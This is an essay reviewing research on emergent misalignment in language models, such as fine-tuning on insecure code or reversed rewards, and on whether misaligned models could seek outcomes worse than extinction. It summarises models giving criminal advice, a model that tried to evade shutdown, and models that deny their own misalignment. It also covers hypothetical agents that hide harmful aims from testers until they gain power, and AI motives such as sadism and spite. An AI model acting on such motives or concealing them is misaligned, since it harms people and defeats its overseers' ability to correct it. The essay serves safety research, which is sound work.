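Much of this comes from an experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw, given without comment or explanation. As they expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

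They also asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. When a user was fed up with their husband, the trained model suggested hiring a hitman. The rate rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

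Betley and colleagues used several controls to find the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, although they did comply with them. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. So the code alone can't be the cause. The researchers hypothesize that the intent behind the answers matters, as the Bayesian calculation would predict.

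They then tried data with almost no content. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue number sequences, and removed the instruction from the training data. The 14,927 sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions in the same format as the training data. Models trained on sequences from an ordinary GPT-4o, or from one told to be helpful, gave almost none.

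The effect doesn't require earlier training as a good assistant. Betley and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the version with post-training. The comparison is rough because the base model answered everything in code. The researchers had to put their questions inside a web program, and a program that displays "join my cult" could count as insecure, misaligned or both. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the Waluigi effect, which would lead us to expect more misalignment after training for good behavior.

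Betley and colleagues also describe the harm in these experiments as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A capable minimizer of V would have reason to behave well until it could do serious damage, so it would be unlikely to tell a researcher who asked for some philosophical thoughts that AIs should enslave humans.

### A reversed score and "AntiGPT"

A sign error in training can itself produce an opposite character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI came close to testing this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini on code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice. One automatic grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones, so the two graders resemble a single score and its negation.

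The models rewarded for inaccuracy became misaligned on unrelated questions, and more so as training went on. Their written reasoning hints that they had taken on bad characters. The original o3-mini's reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. The retrained models sometimes mentioned other identities instead, including a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" and "DAN", a character from prompts that users wrote to get around ChatGPT's rules. With still more training, the answers became incoherent, so the researchers had to measure misalignment at an earlier stage.

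When a model learns by imitation, each sample answer contains many small clues about the sort of person who would write it. A reward contains far fewer because it is one number per answer. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

They looked for that representation in GPT-4o, which they had trained to imitate wrong answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction. They trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text, then picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in the misaligned models. By adding and subtracting these one at a time, they found the ten that controlled misalignment best.

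The strongest feature responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other features involved sarcasm, including one that responded to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense.

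Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens such a persona because the persona makes the wrong answers more likely, and that its other habits then appear as well. The change was also easy to undo. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code returned a model trained on insecure code to nearly normal behavior, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only about 0.5 percent misalignment. This is easier to explain if the network still had its old character available than if training had rebuilt its values.

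Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, which is very different from ordinary development. When the researchers trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Opposite characters can therefore be uncommon even if they are more likely than minimizers of V.

### Why the change spreads beyond code

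The model could have learned from the insecure code only to write flawed programs, and otherwise behaved as before. A decent person who sabotages every program explains the examples exactly as well as a villain who does the same. More examples therefore can't separate the two, and the outcome depends on which was more probable to begin with. People who are otherwise kind but sabotage their customers' software are rare in text.

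How networks learn may be a second reason. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argued the same year that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task. This makes sense if, to be misaligned on only one task, the network has to learn both to give harmful answers and to recognize the subject so that it doesn't give them elsewhere.

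Training data doesn't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. Woodruff reported in 2025 that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences also causes it. In one sample answer from this kind of data, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues compared a Qwen model trained on such preferences with one trained on bad medical advice. They computed a direction for misalignment in each model, and the two directions had an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Perhaps people who express such tastes in the pretraining text are often trying to annoy someone, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

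A model can even learn an opposite character from examples of good behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator. The training examples came from the good Terminator, so the model had evidently learned about the evil one in pretraining.

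### No sign to flip

Reversing V inside a finished network would require changing the sign of whatever part stores it. The reward model usually isn't in the finished product, so V would have to be somewhere in the language model. The closest finding reported so far is from Soligo and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same direction for misalignment, with similarities mostly above 0.8. If one direction separated good conduct from bad on every subject, it would work a little like a sign.

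Li and colleagues found that the similarity doesn't extend to insecure code. In the open model Olmo, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered that rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

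The features found in GPT-4o support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that adding the "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Each feature affected some kinds of bad behavior but not others, as one would expect if the features represented different characters.

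Such a component could still exist. Marks and colleagues warn that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training builds from scratch. If so, researchers would mostly find characters because those are what their tools can detect.

### One in a million

In a 2020 forum discussion prompted by the GPT-2 bug, one commenter estimated the chance that a sign error leads to an AI killing everyone before anybody notices at under one in a million. The estimate applied only to a blank network trained with a reversed objective, which the commenter, having made that mistake many times, expected to learn nothing. The commenter didn't go lower only because very small probabilities are hard to trust.

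Another participant first put the odds at roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered that estimate by about a factor of ten after hearing the argument. Others remained worried because the error had already happened at a major AI company, and a future system might learn faster than expected or have negligent developers. The commenter with the low estimate agreed that sign errors would happen again but didn't expect them to have a large impact, because people would notice and turn the system off.

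That estimate doesn't carry over directly to language models. A sign error in post-training acts on a network that already has skills from pretraining, but post-training changes which answers are likely and doesn't insert an explicit goal. In the two closest experiments we have, a reversed reward made GPT-2 write explicit text and made o3-mini talk about being a bad boy, but neither model searched for the worst outcome it could reach.

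An AI with a reversed goal would need a reason to pretend to be friendly during training, and a simple reversal of the reward punishes friendly answers from the start, so pretending would reduce its reward. The same discussion offered a different reassurance, that a system needs time to learn deception and the error would show first. That argument is weaker now, because today's models can write a convincing lying character before post-training begins.

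The one-in-a-million figure was also about extinction. Something worse than extinction should be even less likely, because it also requires a score that measures suffering accurately.

### Would the opposite result have fit too?

One commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues complained that the persona account could have explained any result. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained and mean well, so if the insecure-code models had stayed friendly, supporters could have pointed to those programmers and declared the account correct. The commenter wanted predictions made before the results were known.

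Suppose that in the calculation above, careless characters start at 10 percent instead of 1.5, malicious ones stay at 0.5, and benign ones make up the rest. After one example, the careless character has a probability of 75 percent and the malicious one 19 percent. So the commenter is right that carelessness can become the leading explanation, but malice has also become 37 times as probable. Its probability rises whenever a malicious programmer is more likely than the average programmer to write such code, however many careless ones there are.

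The essay's defenders replied similarly that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training, and that the examples were too strange to look like ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of them gave every user of a computer full access to a file for no apparent reason. The critic objected that busy programmers do exactly this to make error messages go away.

In a different experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if they lived in the 19th century, for example by claiming that the United States has 38 states. This result is harder to explain both ways, and the critic admitted that it would be a stretch to attribute such names to some obscure group of modern enthusiasts. The objection still applies to emergent misalignment, because the persona account predicts the direction of the change much better than its size.

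### Harm that fades with distance

Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. They trained several open models on four kinds of bad data and tested them on 822 ordinary user requests that had plausible harmful answers. Before training, they measured how far each request was from the training data inside the network. The farther a request was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data.

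Format mattered as well as subject. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, changed the misalignment rate substantially, and the code versions had a weaker effect. In the reported conversions, the rate fell by an average of 52.5 percent.

They then used a larger set of requests to compare four models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil. The average correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.75 for the trained models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. The argument is that if training produced an ordinary evil character, it should behave like a prompted one.

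But the averages combine very different results from individual models. For the evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the evil prompt and the insecure-code training gave almost the same correlation, so the contrast between them depends on the other models. The study used only imitation training, so it did not test the reinforcement-learning results.

The persona account can also explain some of this. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as a probability distribution over personas, not a single persona that behaves the same everywhere. The prompt shifts that distribution further, so a request for medical advice could well bring out the bad-doctor persona. This makes the account more realistic but also harder to refute.

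This dispute matters less than it may seem for the choice between an opposite character and a negated objective. An agent that minimized V would try to do harm wherever it could, however little a request resembled its training data. Harm that fades as requests become less like the training data therefore fits such an agent even worse than it fits an evil character.

### Goals that belong to no character

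A more serious gap in the argument is that a network might acquire goals that no character has. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting values have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, without human games to imitate. These networks had no character to select, so their ability to pursue a goal must have come from the training itself. Enough reinforcement learning could have a similar effect on a language model.

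They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. People in the field call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to play. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the mechanism could learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention, even though none of the personas cared about engagement.

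This kind of mechanism could deceive people even when no character the network plays is lying. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, a search for a dishonest character would find nothing, because Bob doesn't know about them.

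One experiment suggests that a model's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. On heads the user would ask a question about dice, and on tails they would request a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model usually gave each result about half the probability. The experiment can't show whether the network itself has acquired preferences or the Assistant's traits have spread to everything it writes.

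Characters seem likely to remain important because post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which a helpful person could have given the desired answer, and a network can reuse a skill more easily than it can build a new one. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the persona account hadn't become noticeably worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they thought it plausible that this would change.

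A commenter on the essay, drawing on the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that heavy training on long tasks will gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text. The system in that forecast ends up wanting to write code that works, budget its resources, and gain knowledge and power, because training happened to reward those goals. They could be very dangerous to people, but they are neither −V nor the goals of a helpful assistant's opposite.

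Heavy reinforcement learning weakens the case for an opposite character more than it strengthens the case for a minimizer of V. It would make a negated objective more likely only if the network came to pursue its reward as a goal and the sign was wrong during that training. Even then, the network would pursue the reverse of whatever the reward measured. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests, for example, would aim to write code that fails them.

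## How completely misaligned models reverse their values

A negated objective would reverse all of a model's preferences. If the original model chooses outcome A over outcome B 95 percent of the time, its negation chooses A 5 percent of the time, because changing the sign of every value turns each probability *p* into 1 − *p*. The two sets of values would have a correlation of −1. A bad character, such as the sadist or the tyrant described earlier, keeps some of the original preferences, so its values could have almost any correlation above −1 with the original model's.

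The obvious test is to give a model the same long list of choices before and after it becomes misaligned. Nobody seems to have done this with choices between futures for the world. Researchers have measured how misaligned models describe themselves, what kinds of harm appear in their answers, and which tasks a model picks when it plays a villain.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

In April 2026, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko published *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, which tested whether a misaligned model's account of itself matches its behavior. They trained six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, each on a different kind of bad example: insecure code, or bad advice about finance, extreme sports, medicine, security or law. They asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, about stereotypes, dangerous activities and sensitive social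 topics, and had another model rate the answers for harm.

Next they showed each copy two descriptions of AI systems at a time and asked which system it resembled more. One system was cautious and balanced, and the other was harmful, such as an assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary. They also showed each copy one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind and asked which it would be more likely to write. They repeated much of this with Llama 3.1 70B. In the first three rows below, the Qwen figures are ranges across all three models.

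| Training data | Qwen: calls itself misaligned | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Llama: calls itself misaligned | Llama: picks its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 1% | 25% |
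| Security advice | 0% | 97% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% | 14% | 41% |

The Qwen model trained on security advice gave harmful answers to more of the questions than any other model, yet it called itself aligned every time. The Qwen model trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97 percent of the time and its own harmful ones only 14 percent. The one trained on financial advice, however, picked its own harmful answers 99 percent of the time.

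Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the top half of the table "coherent-persona" and those in the bottom half "inverted-persona". "Inverted" refers to the mismatch between what the model does and how it describes itself, not to a model that plays the opposite of a helpful, honest assistant. The coherent models, which do harm and identify with it, come closest to that opposite character.

The models' self-descriptions also moved only part of the way toward misalignment. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the original Qwen model rated itself 0.04. The three inverted-persona models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, whereas an exact reversal would give 0.96. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), an earlier study of OpenAI models including GPT-4.1, reported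 an average self-rating of 0.04 before the harmful training and 0.53 after it. Training the models to behave well again lowered the average to 0.19.

A hidden minimizer of V would also call itself aligned while doing harm, but it would have reason to hide its harmful answers too.

The models give harmful answers inconsistently, whereas the negation of a reliably harmless assistant would be reliably harmful. The table counts a question toward a model's score if any of the ten answers was harmful, and every model scored lower when the researchers took only one answer per question. If all questions were equally risky, a model whose answers were harmful 10 percent of the time would score 65 percent on this measure.

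To look for the cause of the mismatch, Weckauff and colleagues computed two directions inside each Qwen model. One separates the model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, and the other separates cases where it rated itself misaligned from cases where it rated itself aligned. The two directions were almost orthogonal in all six models. Classifiers trained to recognize harmful answers couldn't reliably predict the self-ratings, or vice versa. Training can therefore change how a model behaves without changing how it describes itself.

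This doesn't explain which models end up with a mismatch, because the directions were just as unrelated in the coherent models, where conduct and self-description changed together. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the legal, security and code examples strengthened the traits behind harmful conduct but not those behind the self-description. They don't know which property of the data makes the difference.

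They also mention that a model might react to the wording of the two descriptions without identifying with either system. For example, an assistant that gives terrible legal advice could correctly deny resembling one that lectures people about gender roles. The test that used the models' own answers is less open to this objection, and it divided the models in the same way.

### What the harmful answers contain

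In many of the published examples, the model recommends crimes. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then told it that they needed money quickly. The model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. In Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the original insecure-code experiment, a model recommends stealing cargo from ships.

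Another group of answers concerns power and people who abused it. The interview describes a model that put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the same research, Evans (2025) mentions sympathy for Nazism and other extreme ideologies. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on over a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks such as writing poems. The model then fantasized about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to evade shutdown.

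The mixture depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Among the models trained on bad advice, those trained on subtly wrong examples made fewer illegal suggestions and gave fewer absurd answers than those trained on obviously wrong ones. These differences are hard to explain as negation. All these models started from GPT-4o, and one set of preferences has only one negation, so they should all have become bad in the same way.

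The mixture also depends on what researchers ask. Wang and colleagues' main test had 44 prompts, including about ten on health and five on seeking power. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. That definition is sensible for a safety test, but it doesn't distinguish sadistic answers from fraudulent ones.

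None of the published breakdowns seems to have a category for cruelty for its own sake, so we can't say how often it occurs. Most of the examples above are about money, power or contempt, and would suit a gangster or a tyrant better than a torturer. The story from Evans's interview about traveling back in time to kill Einstein in the crib is vicious, but it isn't about prolonged suffering. The advice to poison a husband could come from a character who enjoys the thought, or from one who is repeating what villains usually say.

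The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, thinks the models mostly output whatever would sound most evil at that moment and aren't strategic about evil. In his account, they deceive people because deception is evil, without seriously trying to fool anyone. An agent that minimized V would care about the consequences of an answer, not how wicked it sounded.

### Choices between tasks

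In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measure a model's preferences over outcomes. They describe two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeat each question with the options swapped, in case the model favors whichever comes first, and combine many choices into a ranking.

No published study seems to have used this method on an emergently misaligned model. Nor does anyone seem to have tested such a model for sadism or spite, for instance by letting it give up something it wants to make a stranger worse off. Having the model rank the five futures from earlier sections would be a good first step. A model that ranked extinction above subjugation would have different values from one that ranked it below, even if both gave the same harmful financial advice.

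The nearest evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately made bad. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including mathematics, coding, fiction and harmful requests, and used its choices to work out a value for each task. They then repeated this while the model played various characters. The evil character was Damien Kross, whose prompt describes cruelty as "the end" for him rather than a means to one.

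The correlation between Kross's values and the Assistant's was −0.146. Kross was the only one of the 15 characters first tried whose preferences correlated negatively with the Assistant's, but an exact negation would have had a correlation of −1. Squaring −0.146 gives about 0.02, so the Assistant's values account for only about 2 percent of the variation in Kross's.

Among the tasks with the more reliable scores, the Assistant's least favorites were helping to bribe employees to leak information, make false claims for herbal supplements, and fake customer videos. If Kross's preferences were the negation of the Assistant's, these would be its favorites. But two of Kross's three favorites were replying to earnest comments, one about standing up for one's beliefs and one about renewable energy, perhaps because a reply offers a chance to sneer at somebody. Its least favorite tasks included naming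 three types of renewable energy, which involves nobody it could hurt.

Gemma didn't always stay in character, which may have weakened the correlation. When asked what makes a life meaningful, it dropped the role and recommended empathy and personal growth. But a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice had nearly the same correlation, −0.14, without any prompt.

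The closest thing to a full reversal was a much larger Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues trained to be a sadist. Half of its 1,485 training examples were a sadist's answers, and the other half came from emergent-misalignment data about medicine and finance. The trained model chose the harmful task in 78 percent of pairs. It was about as good at mathematics and general knowledge as before. When a prompt also told it to be a sadist, harmful requests were among its favorite subjects and mathematics came last. Language models can therefore play sadists with fairly consistent tastes, but a model deliberately trained to be one provides little evidence about how often sadists appear by accident.

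All these figures describe choices between tasks. A model's preference for writing a threatening letter over solving an equation doesn't show whether it prefers extinction to endless torment. A ranking of outcomes might not predict its behavior either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) ranked outcomes by how strongly models preferred them, then entered the models in imaginary competitions where a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The paper compared the models' work for preferred outcomes with their work for unwanted ones, and reports a gap between what models prefer and how they behave.

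Personality research offers an indirect reason to expect some sadism. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, studied narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in 318 people. They found that a tendency to feel good when others suffer connected these traits. They also gave language models such traits by training them on as few as 36 questionnaire items. If the models learned the human pattern from people's writing, a manipulative character may also tend to enjoy other people's pain. However, the study's main questionnaire has no scale for sadism.

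### One dimension from good to evil?

Yudkowsky drew a very different lesson from emergent misalignment. In February 2025, in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called it "possibly" the best AI news of the year so far. The result suggested to him that all good things, even writing secure code, were getting tangled up inside the model as "a central preference vector". On this reading, the model has "a central good-evil discriminator", and training it to write insecure code pushes the discriminator towards evil, so the model turns bad in other ways too.

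If that is right, an opposite character is closer to a negated objective than the evidence so far suggests. Training would act on a single quantity that represents general goodness, and reversing that quantity would reverse everything that depends on it.

Yudkowsky called the idea "extremely speculative" and said a better explanation might replace it within a week. He pointed out that the retrained models could still speak English, so their abilities couldn't be very tangled up with their values. He also attributed the tangle to the general messiness of language models and didn't expect it to survive in a superintelligence. His posts were about how long developers could keep getting useful work out of AI before it turned on them, and he never claimed in them that the model contains V.

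There is evidence that misaligned models trained on different data share something internally. Besides the similar misalignment directions mentioned earlier, Soligo (2025) reported that removing one model's direction also made models trained on other data behave better. Wang and colleagues found that they could tell all their misaligned models from the aligned ones by the change in the "toxic persona" feature alone. The feature became more active even when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests. In Weckauff and colleagues' Qwen models, the direction for harmful answers after medical training had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with the directions after legal and security training, even though these models described themselves in opposite ways.

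So harmful conduct may well have a common core, though not in every case. Li and colleagues found no such similarity for insecure code in the Olmo model. The traits appear together by default, but training can separate them with some effort. Soligo also reported in the talk that a model can learn to be misaligned on only one subject, although mixing in good advice on other subjects isn't enough to achieve this.

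Other work also suggests that harmful traits can be separated from one another. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) looked for features that distinguish a ruthless manipulator's answers to personality questionnaires from a kind person's, and found ones for manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. It reports that steering with such features can produce exploitation without deception, which we wouldn't expect if there were a single axis from good to evil. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* maps "evil" as just one of 53 traits, but this is weaker evidence because the method computes a direction for every trait that researchers put into it, whether or not the traits are distinct.

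Gilg and colleagues found a "preference vector" in Gemma that seems to represent whatever the current character wants, rather than goodness. They trained a simple predictor on Gemma's activations to estimate how much the Assistant would like a task. The same predictor worked to some extent for Kross, with a correlation of 0.24 between its estimates and Kross's actual preferences. Adding the predictor's direction to the activations raised Kross's evilness rating from 3.1 to 4.9 but left the Assistant's at the bottom of the scale.

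With Gemma as the Assistant, the predictor scored harmless answers 4.52 points higher than harmful ones. With Gemma as Kross, it scored harmful answers 1.15 points higher, about a quarter of the gap an exact reversal would give. In Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

The trained sadist is more informative because its character was trained into the network, not just described in a prompt. If training had reversed the Assistant's scale of preferences, the predictions of a predictor trained on the Assistant would have had a strong negative correlation with the sadist's preferences. If both characters had used the same scale for "what I want", the correlation would have been strongly positive. It was −0.10, so the predictor was nearly useless for the sadist. The sadist apparently had its own preferences, stored at least partly in a different way. This evidence comes from one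 model, and the sadist's preferences were harder to measure than the Assistant's.

Mowshowitz argues from the models' behavior that "an inversion would look different". Post-training teaches a model many behaviors that are neither good nor evil, such as how to act as an assistant, and these behaviors don't seem to reverse. Many of the evil answers also break rules that nobody had to teach the model. Mowshowitz proposes instead that the model turns against norms in general and draws on many different cartoon villains.

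Mowshowitz also proposed an experiment that could help settle this. Developers would teach a model an arbitrary taboo, for example that "Shibboleth" is a curse word it must never use, and then train it on malicious code. If the model starts saying "Shibboleth" all the time, the training has reversed what it was taught. A model imitating a villain from its pretraining text would have no particular reason to use the word, although it might if that villain liked breaking rules.

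Yudkowsky has since become less enthusiastic about the result. On the website for his and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* calls it a minor positive update. According to the page, the model's "goodness" direction probably isn't "the real deal", and a superintelligence steering hard along it would probably produce a bad world. The direction might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. As an example of poor moral judgment in AI, the page quotes an older Llama model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because this wasn't an ethical activity.

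The same doubt applies to the reversed direction. If a model's representation of goodness partly reflects what people approve of, its reversal will partly reflect what shocks them, and the model might classify giving a fishing lesson as a bad act. If the direction only separates good from bad, like the single "dead or worse" label earlier, reversing it could push a model toward bad things in general without leading it to the worst one.

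## Whether an opposite character could cause outcomes worse than extinction

A character is a hyperexistential risk if it prefers an outcome worse than everyone's quick death and brings it about, even if it doesn't seek the worst possible outcome. Four conditions have to hold for this to happen.

To cause an outcome worse than extinction, the system must want such an outcome more than any other it can reach. That motive has to persist through further training and through the system's own reflection on what it wants. The system also needs control that people can't soon take back, and enough competence to use it. Killing everyone is probably easier than feeding and guarding them for centuries, so a system that wanted to torment people but lacked that competence could well cause extinction instead.

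The probability of the catastrophe is then a product in which each factor assumes the ones before it:

P(motive) × P(persistence | motive) × P(power | motive, persistence) × P(competence | all three)

The argument that an opposite character is more likely than a negated objective mostly concerns the first factor. The other factors could narrow or widen the gap between the two.

| System | Wants something worse than extinction | Motive persists | Gains lasting power | Competent enough |
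|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated objective | yes, if V is accurate about suffering | yes, it would refuse correction | only if it hides its aim at first | needs skills from another source |
| Sadist | yes | uncertain | only if it hides its cruelty at first | has to keep victims alive |
| Tyrant | depends on how harsh its rule is | uncertain | seeks power for its own sake | has to run a society |
| Liar | not as such | uncertain | deception helps | depends on its real aim |
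| Indifferent system | no, except as a threat or by-product | depends on its goal | power helps with most goals | may simply kill everyone |

The negated objective is the most likely to persist. An agent that maximizes −V would use −V to judge a proposal to correct its sign, and so would reject it. More reflection would make it better at finding outcomes that V ranks low. A sadist might change its mind, or its taste for cruelty might be shallow enough for the next round of training to remove.

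The tyrant is a borderline case. The earlier example scored subjugation at −50, below extinction, but many people under real dictatorships would rather live than die. A tyranny is worse than extinction only if it relies on terror, or punishes dissent so severely that its subjects would be better off dead. The liar matters mainly in combination with another motive, since a sadist who lies well can pass tests that an honest one would fail.

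An indifferent system has no wish for anyone to suffer, but it could still cause suffering on purpose. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, mainly concerns suffering that advanced agents cause deliberately in conflicts with each other. If one AI cares about people and its rival doesn't, the rival can threaten to torture people to win concessions, and may carry out the threat to stay credible.

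### Which cruel motives want people alive

*Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake* (Statman, 2022) describes cruelty as a disposition to delight in inflicting suffering on others, and equates it with what psychologists call everyday sadism. An agent with this disposition needs living victims, so it gains nothing from extinction.

Spite, unlike sadism, can be satisfied without the victim suffering. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. If a man wants his garden to outlive him, a spiteful neighbor can be content to pave it over after his funeral, but a sadist gets nothing from this because the man never finds out.

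Whether a spiteful agent would stop at extinction depends on whose preferences it wants to frustrate. Killing everyone frustrates nearly all of their strongest preferences at once, which may be enough for an agent that only cares about frustrating people who already exist. An agent that wants to frustrate as many preferences as possible over all time would keep people alive, or create more of them.

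Vengefulness is spite towards those the agent believes have wronged it. Taylor's agenda also lists punitiveness, a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers. A punitive judge need not enjoy punishing. The hyperexistential risk depends on whether the punishment has an upper limit, and Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment. A judge who sought to impose that punishment would regard death as an escape and try to prevent it.

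Macé and colleagues describe several ways these motives could also arise without a villain in the training text or a sign error. If developers keep only the top scorer in a competition, an AI with 10 points can beat a rival with 12 either by earning 3 more or by making the rival lose 3. A reputation for taking revenge even when it leaves the avenger worse off can make others give in sooner. An AI that imitates people may copy their pointless retaliation.

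Training can also fail to correct a punishment that never happens during training. For example, two agents might cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as both cooperate, neither carries out the punishment, so training has no chance to make it milder. The first betrayal after training could then set off endless punishment.

Spite also makes conflict more attractive. Suppose an agent values its own share of a resource minus *s* times its rival's share. Peace gives each of them 50 units, while war destroys half the resource and leaves the agent with 40 and the rival with 10. Peace is worth 50 − 50*s* to the agent and war is worth 40 − 10*s*, so the agent prefers war when *s* is greater than one quarter. A purely selfish agent, with *s* at zero, prefers peace.

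The Center on Long-Term Risk's empirical work used to focus on conflict. Its newer *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers motives for creating suffering outside conflict, so it puts more weight on sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness. The agenda warns that powerful AI systems with such traits could bring about outcomes "significantly worse than destruction of all value".

### The case that the risk is small

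Most opposite characters want something other than suffering. Misaligned models' harmful answers involve fraud, power and contempt more often than torture, and their values reverse only in some areas. Similarly, Macé and colleagues call a general, unconditional preference for doing great harm to others rare in humans. In an experiment by Buckels and colleagues, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, people with various dark traits could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Only the sadists turned up the noise when they realized the opponent wouldn't fight back, and only they would put in extra time and energy for the chance to blast the opponent. So a character can be thoroughly ruthless without wanting a world full of pain.

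Motives that come from training can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models one of two motives for choosing trading ships, either following a charter of fair rules or maximizing profit. They trained the models on documents about dispatchers with that motive, using 190 million tokens in the main case, and then on 8,192 sample decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the samples with ones that favored profit, that figure fell to 13 percent. In the reverse test, the rate at which the profit model followed its motive fell from 92 to 46 percent.

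If cruelty were as shallow as these motives, a little ordinary training might remove it. But the model with the 164 changed samples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A model could likewise stop talking like a sadist but still act like one, and developers who only chatted with it would think the problem was solved.

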